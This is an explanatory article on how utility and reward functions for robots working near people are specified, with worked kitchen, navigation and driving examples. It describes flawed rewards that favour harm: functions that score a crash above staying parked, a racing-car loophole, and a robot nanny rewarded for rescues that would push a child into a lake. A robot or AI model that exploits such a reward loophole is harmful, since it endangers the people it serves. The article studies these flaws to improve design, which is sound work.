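# Utility-based models of robot action around people: how they are specified and where they fail

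## What does it mean for a robot to act on a utility function?

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A robot acts on a utility function when its software predicts the possible outcomes of each available action, scores them and picks the action with the highest average score. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain. Roboticists have applied versions of it to self-driving cars, robot arms and machines that work alongside people.

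A robot working alone in a warehouse can act on a few numbers that weigh time, energy and damaged goods. If the same robot works in a kitchen with an elderly resident, somebody also has to decide how bad it is to startle her, block her way to the sink or leave the floor wet where she walks. Most of the problems with these models start with such decisions, but they are hard to discuss without a few definitions.

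### The vocabulary

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, for example that the floor is dirty, the resident is in the bedroom, and the battery is half full. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state. Since the result is rarely certain, the model includes *transition probabilities*, the chances of each possible next state given the current state and the action. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions. The *reward* is the number assigned to a single step, and a trajectory's *utility* is the sum of its rewards.

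The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the robot takes action a, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, and Σ sums over all outcomes. An outcome can be a single result or a whole trajectory. The rule is to take the action with the largest EU(a). If two actions tie, either will do.

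Different fields use different names for utility, which *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compares. In reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, the utility of a trajectory is called its "return". Motion planning and control theory use *cost*, which is utility with the sign reversed, so the planner minimizes cost instead of maximizing utility. The resulting action is the same whether a fall has a cost of 500 or a utility of −500.

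### When to mop the kitchen floor

Suppose a household robot has to mop the kitchen, and the resident may walk across the floor while it is wet. The numbers here are invented. Mopping now is worth +5 for a clean floor, but there is a 2% chance of a fall, which is worth −500. Waiting is worth only +3, because the floor stays dirty for longer, but it cuts the chance of a fall to 0.1%.

Mop now: 5 + 0.02 × (−500) = 5 − 10 = −5

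Wait: 3 + 0.001 × (−500) = 3 − 0.5 = +2.5

So the robot waits, although mopping at once would end well 98 times in 100.

The robot's choice depends on the size of the utilities, not just their order. If the fall has a utility of −100 instead, mopping now comes to +3 and waiting comes to +2.9, so the robot mops, even though a fall is still by far the worst outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a similar example about taking an umbrella, in which changing the utilities reverses the advice without changing the order of the outcomes. However, multiplying every outcome's utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes the choice.

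The probabilities matter as much as the utilities. If a fall has a utility of −500, mopping now has a higher expected utility than waiting only when its risk of causing a fall is below 0.5%. A robot that cannot distinguish a 0.4% risk from a 0.6% risk will sometimes choose wrongly, even if its utilities were chosen carefully.

### Rules and goals

A designer could avoid this arithmetic by giving the robot a rule never to mop while someone is at home. Many robots have worked more or less this way. *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (Yang, 2023) describes behaviour-based robots, whose controllers run a set of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles or recharging, and mostly settle conflicts among them by a built-in order of priority. These robots react quickly and need no elaborate model of the world. Anyone can also read a rule and check whether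 the robot obeyed it.

But if someone never goes out, the rule against mopping leaves their floor permanently dirty. Giving safety strict priority over cleaning has the same effect, since mopping always carries some risk. The designer can add exceptions, but each one requires judging that some small risk is worth taking, so the designer is still trading safety against cleaning, only without assigning numbers to them.

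A goal that the robot either meets or misses has a different problem, which is that it doesn't penalize delay before the deadline. Suppose the goal is "the floor is clean by evening and nobody has fallen". If mopping now meets it with a probability of 98% and waiting with 99.9%, a planner that maximizes the chance of success will wait, just as the utility model does. But the planner would also wait another four hours to raise that chance from 99.90% to 99.91%, whereas a utility function can penalize the delay.

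Both problems are worse when a robot works near people. Yang points out that the dynamics of social settings are typically unknown and unpredictable, so a designer can hardly write a rule for every case in advance. The aims also conflict. Knox and colleagues' list of what matters in driving includes progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, the passengers' experience and effects on pedestrians and cyclists, but the car can take only one action at a time. Utilities handle the uncertainty and the trade-offs in a single calculation. This was also the reason for using them in the Utilibot, an early design for a household robot that would weigh its actions by their effects on human well-being.

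### Chains of decisions

A robot that decides to mop has to act again a second later. The standard model for such chains of decisions is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and a reward for each step, usually with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives rewards less weight the later they come. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A solution is a *policy*, which assigns an action to every state, and the best policy has the highest expected utility over the trajectories it produces. To find it, a planner scores each action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting well from the next state on. In this model, mopping leads to a state with a wet floor, in which the robot can still call out a warning when the resident approaches.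 The value of mopping therefore depends on how well the robot can give that warning, and the risk is no longer a fixed 2%.

An MDP assumes that the robot can observe the state directly. Often it cannot, since no camera shows whether the resident is about to get up from her chair. The *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP) adds observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The robot then keeps a *belief*, a probability for every possible state, as Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022) explain in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*. After each observation, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule, raising the probability of the states that made the observation more likely and lowering that of the others. The policy assigns actions to beliefs instead of states. In one of their examples, a self-driving car at a crossing without signals may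 slow down to gather information about what the pedestrians intend, and reach its destination sooner as a result.

The kitchen example shows why gathering information can be worthwhile. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 2% risk comes from a 10% chance that the resident is about to cross the floor and a 20% chance that she slips if she does. Looking down the hall reduces utility by 0.5 and tells the robot whether she is coming. Nine times in ten the robot then mops safely for +5, and one time in ten it waits, for +2.5 as before. The expected utility is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2.5 − 0.5 = 4.25, which is higher than for mopping or waiting without looking, even though looking changes only the robot's belief. *How to be Helpful?* (2017), which uses a POMDP to plan a robot's share of a joint task, makes the same observation about communication, which a robot can use purely to clear up its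 uncertainty about the task or its human partner.

A robot with an unreliable sensor may need more than one observation before it acts. Lauri and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook problem in which an agent faces two doors. One hides a treasure (+10) and the other a tiger (−100). The agent can also listen, which has a reward of −1 and gives the correct answer 85% of the time. After the agent listens once, opening the door that seems safe has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If it listens again and hears the same answer, its belief that the door is safe rises to about 97%, and the expected reward of opening it rises to about +6.7.

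### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Instead of going by the average, a robot could guard against the worst case or plan for the most likely result. One argument for using the average is based on the long run. Over 1,000 moppings at the odds above, mopping at once leads to about 20 falls and waiting leads to about one, and the average utility per mopping will very probably be close to the expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists objections to this argument, and two of them apply here. Many decisions do not repeat often enough for the average to mean much to the person concerned. The argument also depends on the trials being independent, but a resident who has broken a hip may well be more likely to fall again.

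The more influential answer is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It starts from preferences, with no numbers attached. Imagine someone who compares *lotteries*, options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. The theorem makes four assumptions about her comparisons:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
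- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if A is at least as good as B, it remains so when the same chance of some third option C replaces part of each.

Her preferences satisfy all four if and only if some utility function exists such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. That function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives a compact version of the proof, which constructs the function. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which she would be indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that yields the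 best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The −500 in the kitchen has the same kind of meaning. If a dirty floor with no fall counts as 0, someone for whom −500 is the right number is indifferent between leaving the floor dirty and cleaning it with a 1% risk of a fall.

People do not always meet these conditions, and it is not obvious that they should. Completeness requires a settled view on every trade-off, but a resident may have none on whether a lower chance of lying undiscovered after a fall is worth having a camera in the bathroom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that, as a result, a reward function cannot express goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable goods.

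Continuity implies that some chance of death is small enough to accept for a trivial gain. Many people deny this when asked, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) argues that they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. That seems a good reply as a description of how people behave. Someone who still rejects continuity can rank aims strictly, so that no amount of a lesser aim makes up for a loss in a higher one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for such rankings.

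Independence faces the best-known counterexample, from the economist Maurice Allais. Offered $2,400 for certain, or a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, many people take the certain sum. Offered a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500, many of the same people take the second. No utility function over amounts of money yields both choices. The first requires 0.34 × U($2,400) to exceed 0.33 × U($2,500) + 0.01 × U($0), and the second requires the reverse. A robot that served such a person by maximizing expected utility over those amounts would get at least one of the two choices wrong by her lights, whatever numbers its designer had picked. (One way out is to count the disappointment of missing a sure thing as part of the outcome.)

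Applied to whole trajectories, the four axioms assign each trajectory a single number, but they don't guarantee that this number is a sum of rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the further condition needed. When the same step is added before two possible futures, the strength of the preference between them must either stay the same or shrink by a factor that depends only on the added step. Ordinary preferences can violate this condition. A resident may shrug off one interruption but be furious at the third within an hour, while a reward that depends only on the current step is the same for each. A designer can fix this by adding a count of interruptions to the state, but only if someone has anticipated the problem.

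Even when every axiom holds, the theorem guarantees only consistency. Suppose a designer mistakenly types +500 for a fall. Mopping now then scores +15 and waiting scores +3.5, so the robot mops, and it will keep preferring actions that make falls more likely. Its choices still satisfy all four axioms. Any robot that maximizes the expected value of any function satisfies them, so coherent behaviour is no evidence that the function is a good one. The theorem does not connect the robot's numbers to the preferences that matter, which are people's, whether a designer wrote the numbers or the robot learned them from what people do. There was no accepted test of that connection in 2021, when Knox and colleagues reported that they had found no research on how to measure how well a utility function conforms to the interests of the people it affects.

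## Which outcomes count, and how are they weighed against each other?

A designer has to decide what a robot's numbers measure before anyone can check them against people's preferences. Cloos (2005), in *The Utilibot Project*, chose human health. The Utilibot would mop the floor, make tea and wipe the kitchen counter, always taking the action with the best expected effect on its user's health. Cloos took this aim from utilitarianism, the ethical theory that judges an action by the total well-being it produces.

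### The Utilibot

One of the design's four parts, the *user network*, estimates the user's health. It is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each link has a probability, such as the chance of a stroke given high blood pressure. The user fills in a medical questionnaire, and the robot uses her answers to adjust these probabilities. She also wears a monitor that transmits her heart trace, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen, and the robot updates its estimate as the readings come in.

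The *environment network* represents hazards in the house in the same way, with links for risks such as falling on a wet floor or being poisoned by carbon monoxide. It includes a map of where dangerous products are and where injuries are likely. The *decision network* joins these two networks, adds the robot's possible actions and assigns a utility to each outcome. The *planner* then treats the result as an MDP and computes a policy. To decide when to mop, the robot would use the resident's habits and calendar to find a time when she is unlikely to cross the wet floor. It could also ask her whether she will be in the kitchen in the next twenty minutes.

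The utilities run from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs. In Cloos's example, a body temperature of 108°F (42°C) or higher is fatal and has a utility of −1000, while a high fever of 104°F (40°C) might have −800. Cloos argues that such a scale avoids arbitrariness because the optimal values of vital signs are the same across the species. But biology determines only the ends of the scale. By the von Neumann-Morgenstern definition, a utility of −800 means that the patient is indifferent between the fever and a gamble with a 10% chance of perfect health and a 90% chance of death, since 0.1 × 1000 + 0.9 × (−1000) = −800. If the only alternative were no treatment, a robot with these utilities would choose a treatment with a 15% chance of restoring perfect health and an 85% chance of killing the patient. The fever's utility has to measure how much risk someone would accept to be rid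 of it, rather than how close the temperature is to a fatal one.

Vital signs, injuries and hazards also combine in far too many ways for anyone to score each combination. Cloos therefore proposes a *multi-attribute utility function*, which scores each attribute of an outcome separately and then combines the scores. The simplest version adds them:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the score on the first attribute and w₁ is its weight. Adding the weighted scores works if a loss on one attribute is equally bad whatever the state of the others. Cloos treats the successive harms of a stroke this way. Addition fails when attributes can substitute for each other. A resident who can call for help by telephone or alarm button loses little if one breaks, but a great deal if both do. Knox and colleagues raise a similar doubt about driving, where success may mean both reaching the destination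 and not colliding. A weighted sum of those two attributes cannot give full marks for achieving both and nothing for achieving only one.

The health scale assigns no value to a clean floor. Cloos leaves conflicts such as speed against safety to the rewards that somebody specifies when building the planner, so the numbers that are hardest to choose are still missing. Later versions of the robot would add pleasure and pain, measured by questionnaires, and then the well-being of a second person. Cloos reports no trial of this design but suggests laboratory tests, such as feeding the robot the heart trace of a stroke while the user acts out the symptoms.

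### Comfort, safety and progress as numbers

The utility functions that researchers have run on robots near people are much smaller. Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, studied a wheeled robot whose path crosses a person's at right angles. The person wears a device with which the robot can signal, by different vibrations, whether it will yield. The robot plans three seconds ahead and adds up four weighted terms:

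- *Efficiency*: how far the robot will still be from its target, plus the effort of its movements.
- *Human comfort*: the same two quantities for the person.
- *Safety*: a penalty that rises steeply as the two come close.
- *Communication*: a fixed charge for each vibration, because too many would distract or annoy her.

Che and colleagues chose the weights by watching what the robot did in simulation. When comfort weighed far more than the robot's efficiency, the robot gave way whenever a collision threatened. With the weights reversed, it became aggressive. With roughly equal weights, it still tended to give way, because it was usually slower than the person and letting the person pass first was often more efficient. They settled on a comfort-to-efficiency ratio of 2:1 for trials in which the person had priority and 1:5 for trials in which the robot did.

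Twelve people then walked across the robot's path. In the trials where they had priority, they passed in front of it 94% of the time when it communicated through both vibration and motion, 72% when it used motion alone, and 33% when it only avoided collisions. Their average trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were 6.58, 4.58 and 3.33. These results are good evidence for having the robot communicate, although the group was small. They are almost no evidence for the weights, because participants rated their trust under each form of communication, not under each ratio.

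"Comfort" here means a short and easy walk, but other work defines it differently. Chen, Figueredo and Dogar (2018), in *Planning for Muscular and Peripersonal-Space Comfort during Human-Robot Forceful Collaboration*, planned how a robot should hold a board while a person drills into it. They first measured comfort only by muscular effort, the share of each arm joint's maximum strength that the task requires. In early experiments, this measure favoured positions in which the person stood dangerously close to the robot, with the robot's arms in the way, so they added a second comfort term for the distance between the two bodies. They treated the grip's stability as a constraint rather than a term in the sum, so the planner considers only positions in which the robot can hold the board against the force of the drill.

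In social navigation, where robots move among pedestrians, comfort is usually measured by the robot's distance from people. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) lists the common reward terms as a reward for arriving, a penalty for collisions and a penalty for coming uncomfortably close. Some systems add terms for social norms or for groups of people. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026), the robot receives +1 for reaching its goal, −0.5 for hitting a person and −0.05 for hitting an object. Within 0.2 m of a person, it loses more the closer it gets, up to 0.025 for each quarter of a second. Two small terms reward progress (weight 0.03) and penalize fast turning (0.0075).

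Such numbers imply exchange rates that a designer may never have considered. In this case, hitting a person is as bad as hitting ten objects, or as spending five seconds almost touching her (20 steps × 0.025 = 0.5). Whether pedestrians would agree with these rates is an empirical question.

Other recent designs refine the comfort term. *SINRL* (2025) calculates a separate score for each nearby person, with one penalty for the difference between her speed and the robot's and another for entering her personal space. A scaling factor for each person then sets how much her score counts in the total. In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026), the penalty for intruding on someone's space at a given distance increases with the robot's speed.

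A robot can do well on the usual measures and still be unpleasant to have around. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that robots can reach their goals at a high rate while moving abruptly or violating personal space. It models each pedestrian's space as a smooth field instead of a circle with a hard edge, and calls for assessing comfort directly alongside the usual navigation metrics. The distance at which closeness starts to count against the robot also matters. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) describes a reward that penalizes proximity only within 0.2 m, while a common evaluation measure counts discomfort within 0.5 m. A robot that always passes at 0.3 m would receive no proximity penalty in training but would score badly on discomfort.

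In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sorted the rewards used for self-driving cars into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. They found that the simplest and most common safety term is a flat penalty for any collision, which penalizes a scrape while parking as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. One alternative they describe squares the car's speed, adds 0.5, and multiplies the penalty by the result, so the penalty for a collision at speed 10 is about 22 times as large as for one at speed 2. Nine of the publications they reviewed left out passenger comfort.

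A large penalty also cannot guarantee that safety comes first if it is simply added to the rewards, because enough rewards can offset it. In *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot that accompanies a person receives up to +50 for staying near her and −200 for coming too close to an obstacle. The paper describes the −200 as an absolute safety override that strictly puts safety first. But a robot that collects +50 five times and then incurs the penalty ends with +50, which is more than a robot that incurs no penalty but never gets near the person. Raising the penalty to −2,000 only raises the number of rewards needed to offset it. Putting safety strictly first requires either a strict ranking of aims or a constraint.

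### What a weighted sum cannot choose

Even with the right terms, a weighted sum may be unable to express the trade-off that people want. Suppose a robot can take one of three paths past a resident who is reading. Each path has a cost in time and a cost in disturbance, with invented numbers:

| Path | Time | Disturbance | Sum, weights ½ and ½ | Maximum, weights ½ and ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to her chair | 2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
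| Across the middle of the room | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Around by the hall | 10 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

One solution *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every cost and better on at least one. A solution that no other solution dominates is *Pareto-optimal*, and the set of all such solutions is the *Pareto front*. All three paths are on the Pareto front, and a resident could reasonably ask for the middle one.

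But no weights make a weighted sum choose the middle path. Let w be the weight on time and 1 − w the weight on disturbance. The weighted sum is 2w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 8w for the path by the chair, 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w for the path by the hall, and always 7 for the middle path. For the middle path to have the lowest sum, w would have to be below 3/8 to beat the path by the chair and above 5/8 to beat the path by the hall, which is impossible.

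The problem comes from adding the raw costs. If the robot chose between the two extreme paths by tossing a coin, the average cost would be 6 in time and 6 in disturbance, which is better than the middle path on both. Anyone whose utility is a weighted sum of these costs should prefer the coin toss. Someone who prefers the middle path minds one severe disturbance more than several mild ones, so her utility is not linear in disturbance. One fix is to square the costs before adding them. With equal weights, the totals are then 104, 98 and 104, so the robot takes the middle path.

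Another repair replaces the sum with a *weighted maximum*, which multiplies each cost by its weight and counts only the largest result. With equal weights, the middle path scores 3.5 and the others 5, so the robot takes the middle path. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2023) studied this rule for motion planning. Its version adds a very small multiple of the plain sum of costs to break ties, because two paths may share the same largest weighted cost even though one is better on everything else.

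Established results in optimization show how the two rules differ. Every solution that a weighted sum can select is Pareto-optimal. The weighted maximum can select every Pareto-optimal solution, given suitable weights. The weighted sum is certain to do so only if every cost is a convex and continuous function of the trajectory, which roughly means that it is shaped like a single bowl. Obstacles usually break this condition, because a robot can pass to the left or the right of a chair, but a path halfway between the two goes through it.

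Minimizing the largest weighted cost can take more computation than minimizing the sum. For a planner that works with continuous trajectories, it is not fundamentally harder, because the planner can introduce one extra number, require that no weighted cost exceed it, and minimize that number. A planner that searches a network of points needs to remember only the lowest-cost path to each point when it minimizes a sum, but with a maximum, a path that currently looks worse may turn out better once the robot continues along it. The planner can therefore discard a path only if another path to the same point is at least as good on every cost. Wilde and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

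In simulation the gain in choice was considerable. Wilde and colleagues tried 200 random sets of weights with each rule and counted the clearly different trade-offs that resulted:

| Problem | Weighted sum | Weighted maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Path around two obstacles | 9 | 17 |
| Driving near another car | 22 | 29 |
| Network of points, total closeness to obstacles | 11 | 40 |
| Network of points, closest approach to an obstacle | 6 | 10 |

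The computing time was also acceptable. On a network of 2,000 points, a version that kept at most 50 paths to each point found paths within 0.1% of optimal. It took on average 250 times as long as an ordinary search, but still under three seconds. Using an estimate of the remaining distance cut this to under half a second.

These simulations involved no people, so they show that a planner can offer more trade-offs, but not that anyone wants the additional ones. The weighted maximum also ignores every cost except the largest, so with equal weights it prefers costs of 7 and 7 to costs of 8 and 0. That rule badly serves a resident who would happily wait one unit longer to avoid all disturbance. Somebody also still has to choose the weights, which Wilde and colleagues acknowledge remains a challenge.

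Trying evenly spaced weights is a poor way to choose them, even for a weighted sum. In the example above, the robot goes around by the hall for every weight on time below ½ and past the chair for every weight above ½, so nine trial values would produce only two paths. In *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems*, Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022) planned curved paths that traded length against discomfort, and found that evenly spaced weights gave a cluster of similar paths. Their algorithm instead adds new weights where the existing solutions fit worst, measured by *regret*, which is how much worse a path planned for one set of weights performs when another set is the right one. This gives more varied paths, but still covers only the trade-offs that a weighted sum can reach.

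### Eight checks before the robot moves

A designer can find many mistakes in a utility function with pencil and paper. Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks and applied them to 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They examined ten closely, mostly with help from the researchers who wrote them. A utility function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, whereas failing any of the last four is a warning.

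| Check | What to look for | Finding or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards for a way of acting instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 papers shaped the reward; none of the 8 examined closely discussed a guarantee |
| Preference order | Two courses of events that people and the function rank in opposite ways | 7 of 9 functions rank a crash above staying parked |
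| Indifference points | The level of risk at which acting and not acting score the same | None of 9 demands safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Learnable loopholes | A pattern of bad behaviour that raises the score | A racing car that kept to the centre of the track |
| Missing attributes | An outcome people care about that has no term | Passenger experience |
| Redundant attributes | An outcome that counts twice | A collision penalty alongside repair costs |
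| Trial-and-error design | Tuning the function until the trained robot behaves well | All 8 papers whose design process was disclosed |
| Incomplete description | No statement of the reward, discount factor, time step or end conditions | 9 of 10 papers |

*Reward shaping* means adding rewards that guide a robot while it learns. In the driving papers, cars earned rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, for overtaking or for not changing lanes. These rewards reflect rules of thumb for good driving, which are sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues repeat the advice of two standard textbooks to reward the result and leave the method to the robot. Some forms of shaping, including a potential-based kind, are proven not to change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues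 closely examined eight shaped reward functions and found that none kept the shaping separate from the true reward. Only two of those papers acknowledged using shaping.

Around people, it is harder to separate shaping terms, which help a robot learn, from outcomes that matter in themselves. A penalty for coming within 0.2 m of someone helps a robot learn to avoid collisions, but it also reflects a real outcome, because people dislike having a machine that close. A designer who includes the penalty for both reasons should check that it isn't larger than the dislike alone would justify.

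For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine functions for which they could do the calculation gave the crash a higher score, because the reward for half a journey outweighed the penalty for the crash. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a related case, in which a car stuck behind an obstacle is penalized for every second it waits and may score higher by driving into the obstacle.

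The same calculation reveals a flaw in a recent design for robots in crowds. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a reward of +10 for reaching the goal, −20 for a collision, +4 per metre of progress and −0.025 per time step. On a 12-metre route, a robot that hits someone halfway scores 6 × 4 − 20 = +4, minus a small time penalty. A robot that stays where it is receives only the time penalty. If discounting is ignored, as Knox and colleagues do, the collision scores higher. The trained robot will not necessarily run into people, since arriving safely scores about +58, but the function never favours waiting on such a route, however poor the robot's chances of getting through the crowd.

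### How much risk a utility function accepts

A function can rank a crash below staying parked and still be far too tolerant of crashes. To find out how tolerant it is, Knox and colleagues use an *indifference point*, which applies the continuity assumption of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem to three outcomes. The bad outcome is a failed attempt, the middle one is not trying, and the good one is a successful attempt. The indifference point is the probability of success p at which trying and not trying have the same expected utility:

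U(not trying) = p × U(success) + (1 − p) × U(failure)

Suppose a utility function gives a car +1 for each kilometre driven, −100 for each crash, and 0 for staying parked. A car that crashes once every 100 kilometres scores 100 − 100 = 0, the same as a parked one. If it crashes once every 101 kilometres, it scores +1 over that distance, so the function ranks driving above parking. For the function to prefer parking whenever the car would crash more than once every 500,000 kilometres, the penalty would have to be 500,000.

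For each of the nine driving functions, Knox and colleagues calculated how many kilometres per crash a car must average before the function ranks driving above parking. They compared these figures with estimates for human drivers in the United States, based on police-reported collisions. The estimates covered drivers aged 50 to 60, who crash least per kilometre, and those aged 16 and 17, who crash most. They also made a rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that group's risk by 37. Even the strictest function ranked driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers. One of the nine functions came from a racing game, to which road-safety standards do not apply.

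These baselines are rough, as Knox and colleagues say. The law allows 16-year-olds to drive and forbids drunk driving, so what society tolerates presumably lies between the two. But the figures compared with these baselines are so far from them that a better estimate would hardly change the conclusion.

The navigation reward in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* does no better on this test. It gives 0 for standing still away from people, +1 for arriving and −0.5 for hitting a person. If the robot arrives with probability p and otherwise hits someone, the expected reward for setting off is p − 0.5(1 − p), leaving out discounting and the small terms for progress and turning. This is zero when p is one third, so the function ranks setting off above standing still even if the robot hits someone on almost two attempts out of three.

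The kitchen robot fails too. Its utility of −500 for a fall seemed reasonable only because nobody had considered how often the robot would risk one. With +5 for a clean floor, it accepts any risk of a fall below 1% when the only alternative is to leave the floor dirty. If it mops every day, that allows a fall about every 100 days. Allowing no more than one fall in 30 years would require a utility of about −55,000 for a fall.

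One practical argument for small penalties is that a robot that is still learning collides often, and if every collision carries a large penalty, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens but deny that it justifies a lenient utility function. Designers can instead start the robot with a reasonably good policy, or begin training with a small collision penalty and gradually raise it to its true value. This seems right, because the penalty that helps a beginner learn differs from the penalty that reflects how bad a collision is, and a designer who uses one number for both will get at least one of them wrong.

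### Trial and error

Many designers set their weights by trial and error. They write down a weighted sum, train the robot, watch what it does, adjust the weights and repeat until the behaviour looks acceptable. Knox and colleagues learned how the rewards were designed in eight of the driving papers, and all eight used some version of this process. From informal conversations, they suspect that it is just as common in other fields.

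Trial and error removes the worst faults, and Knox and colleagues suggest that this is why they saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. But they worry about overfitting. The designer adjusts the numbers until one learning method, trained for a certain time in a certain setting, produces good behaviour. If the robot then trains for longer or works somewhere else, nobody knows how it will behave with the same numbers. The practice also biases comparisons between learning methods towards the one the designer used while tuning. In 2021, Knox and colleagues knew of no research into these consequences.

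The practice has continued in the 2026 system that senses pedestrians' legs, whose weights were "selected empirically through preliminary training runs" to balance the sizes of the different terms. This balance may well help a robot learn, but it has no particular connection with how much a pedestrian minds being crowded compared with how much anyone minds a slower robot. Abouelazm and colleagues call for future research on a framework to validate rewards.

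One way to avoid tuning is to express every attribute in the same unit. Knox and colleagues suggest money, because governments already put prices on some of the hardest attributes to value. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure used to value small reductions in the risk of death. At that rate, mopping a floor, if worth $10, would justify at most a 1 in 1.16 million risk of death. Using prices at least lets people see the exchange rate and dispute it. Prices are harder to find for being startled or for feeling watched for an hour.

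Watching the robot is still useful if it changes the designer's view of what matters. Knox and colleagues accept such revisions if they improve the measurement of outcomes and do not merely help the robot learn. Chen and colleagues made one after seeing where their drilling robot positioned people. They had assumed that comfort depended on muscular effort, but learned from the early experiments that it also depended on distance.

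## Why might a robot rewarded for rescue create the danger?

Each of a robot's numbers can look sensible on its own and still add up to a reward for causing harm. Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022), in *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, illustrate this with an imaginary robot nanny that looks after a child beside a lake. Their argument has four premises:

1. The robot chooses the actions with the highest total utility over time.
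2. A child in the water has a utility of −0.2, which is small because she may not drown, and a rescued child has +0.5.
3. Leaving the child alone has a utility of 0.
4. The robot is confident that it can get her out.

Pushing her in and rescuing her then yields −0.2 + 0.5 = +0.3, which is more than 0, so the robot pushes. Each further round yields another +0.3, so ten rounds yield +3.

The robot doesn't need to be certain of the rescue to push. Suppose that drowning has a utility of −1, the lowest value on the paper's scale, and that the rescue succeeds with probability p. Pushing has an expected utility of −0.2 + 0.5p − (1 − p) = 1.5p − 1.2, which is positive whenever p is above 0.8, so the robot would push even if it expected almost one child in five to drown. A larger penalty for drowning lowers the risk it accepts, but a robot that is good enough at rescuing will still push, whatever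 the penalty.

### Scoring the whole sequence

Yun and colleagues conclude that a robot should not simply collect the utilities of separate states. They propose an *aggregation function*, a rule that turns the utilities of successive states into one score for the sequence. It should rank rescuing a child once above rescuing her, pushing her back in and rescuing her again. Their model has four states:

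- *In the water* (w₂): −0.2
- *Rescued* (w₁): +0.5
- *Home, rescued* (w₃): the robot has gone home after the rescue, +0.5
- *Home, abandoned* (w₄): the robot has gone home and the child is still in the water, −0.3

They compare three ways of scoring a sequence of states. The *mean* is the states' average utility. The *blame* score adds up only the negative utilities, excluding that of the starting state, presumably because the robot did not cause it. It then divides the total by the number of states with negative utility. In the paper's figures, that count includes the starting state and every repeat. The *occurrence-discounted* score does the same, but first divides each negative utility by the number of times that state has occurred so far.

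For the sequence "in the water, rescued, in the water", the blame score is −0.2 / 2 = −0.1. The occurrence-discounted score is half of that, −0.05, because the child is in the water for the second time. The paper gives these results:

| Sequence | Mean | Blame | Occurrence-discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the water | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| In the water, home abandoned | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| In the water, rescued | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
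| In the water, rescued, home rescued | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| In the water, rescued, in the water | 0.03 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| In the water, rescued, in the water, home abandoned | −0.05 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| In the water, rescued, in the water, rescued | 0.15 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
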